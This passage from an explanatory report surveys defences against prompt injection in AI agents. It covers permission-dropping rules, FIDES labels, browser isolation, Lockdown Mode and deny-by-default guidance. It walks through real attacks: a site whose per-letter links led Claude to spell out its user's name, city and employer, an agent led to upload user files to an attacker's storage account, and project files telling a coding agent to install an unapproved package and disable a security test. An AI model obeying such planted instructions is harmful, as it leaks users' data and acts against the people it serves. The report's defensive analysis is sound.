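| Sending | Write a draft for the user to send | The user sends the draft to a false address or believes a false approval |

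Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change during a session. The agent might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It must not regain that ability while poisoned text could still be in its context. FIDES similarly gives up tools when it reads hidden data, but it checks each call separately and can keep the tools that the policy still allows.

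Willison thinks cutting off communication is usually the least disruptive choice, but it is hard to do completely. An agent can leak data by opening a web address that contains it or, as in the SpAIware attack, by displaying an image. Anthropic restricted Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, which blocked any address the model made up. The researcher Ayush Paul found that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message telling Claude to spell out its user's name by following the links. Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

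Lists of approved destinations have similar gaps. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, could contact only certain domains, but one was Anthropic's own file storage service. The security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could supply their own account key and have the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and an image in such an email could send data to an attacker when the user opened the message. Both rules worked as written but covered fewer routes than their designers had assumed.

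Users can also undo the protection by connecting a mail tool and a web tool from different suppliers, which may create the trifecta without any developer having chosen it. Meta adds that its rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer, and that it can fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule suits agents that can do their job with two of the three properties. Separation has greater drawbacks because it is meant to keep all three.

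### What companies had deployed by late 2026

Microsoft has gone furthest in offering labels to developers. In May 2026, it added FIDES to Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). The release doesn't show that many companies use FIDES or that Microsoft's own assistants do.

Browser makers have added partial isolation. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes each website as a separate trust zone, because browsers normally stop one site from reading the user's private data on another. But an agent that works across several sites can carry data between them. Google Cloud says Chrome's agent can reach only sites relevant to its current task. According to SecurityWeek, a second Google model, which can veto actions, receives only a description of each proposed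 action and no unfiltered web content. But Chrome's main planning model still reads the pages, so the planner is not separated from web content.

ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began offering to personal accounts in June 2026. It limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but OpenAI acknowledges that an injection can still reach the model and affect its answers. OpenAI's security chief said the mode was meant for people at higher risk, because it makes the product less useful.

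Advice to companies follows the same pattern. In its enterprise guide, published in August 2026, OpenAI advises them to prevent untrusted content from authorising consequential actions by itself. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the project's files contain instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Rules outside the model block both changes, and the agent can propose its fix but can't put it into the finished product. The SANS Institute and Amazon's cloud division likewise recommend denying every tool call that no rule allows, in guidance covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. Both approaches put a monitor around an ordinary agent, without requiring a planner that is kept from reading untrusted text.

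For coding agents, Anthropic relies heavily on auto mode. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models at the time. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a package with instructions to download model files before running the tests, where the download is actually a program that steals data. Legitimate packages include similar instructions, and a coding agent often can't do its work without following them. This need to follow instructions from untrusted sources may be one reason separated planners have made little headway with coding agents.
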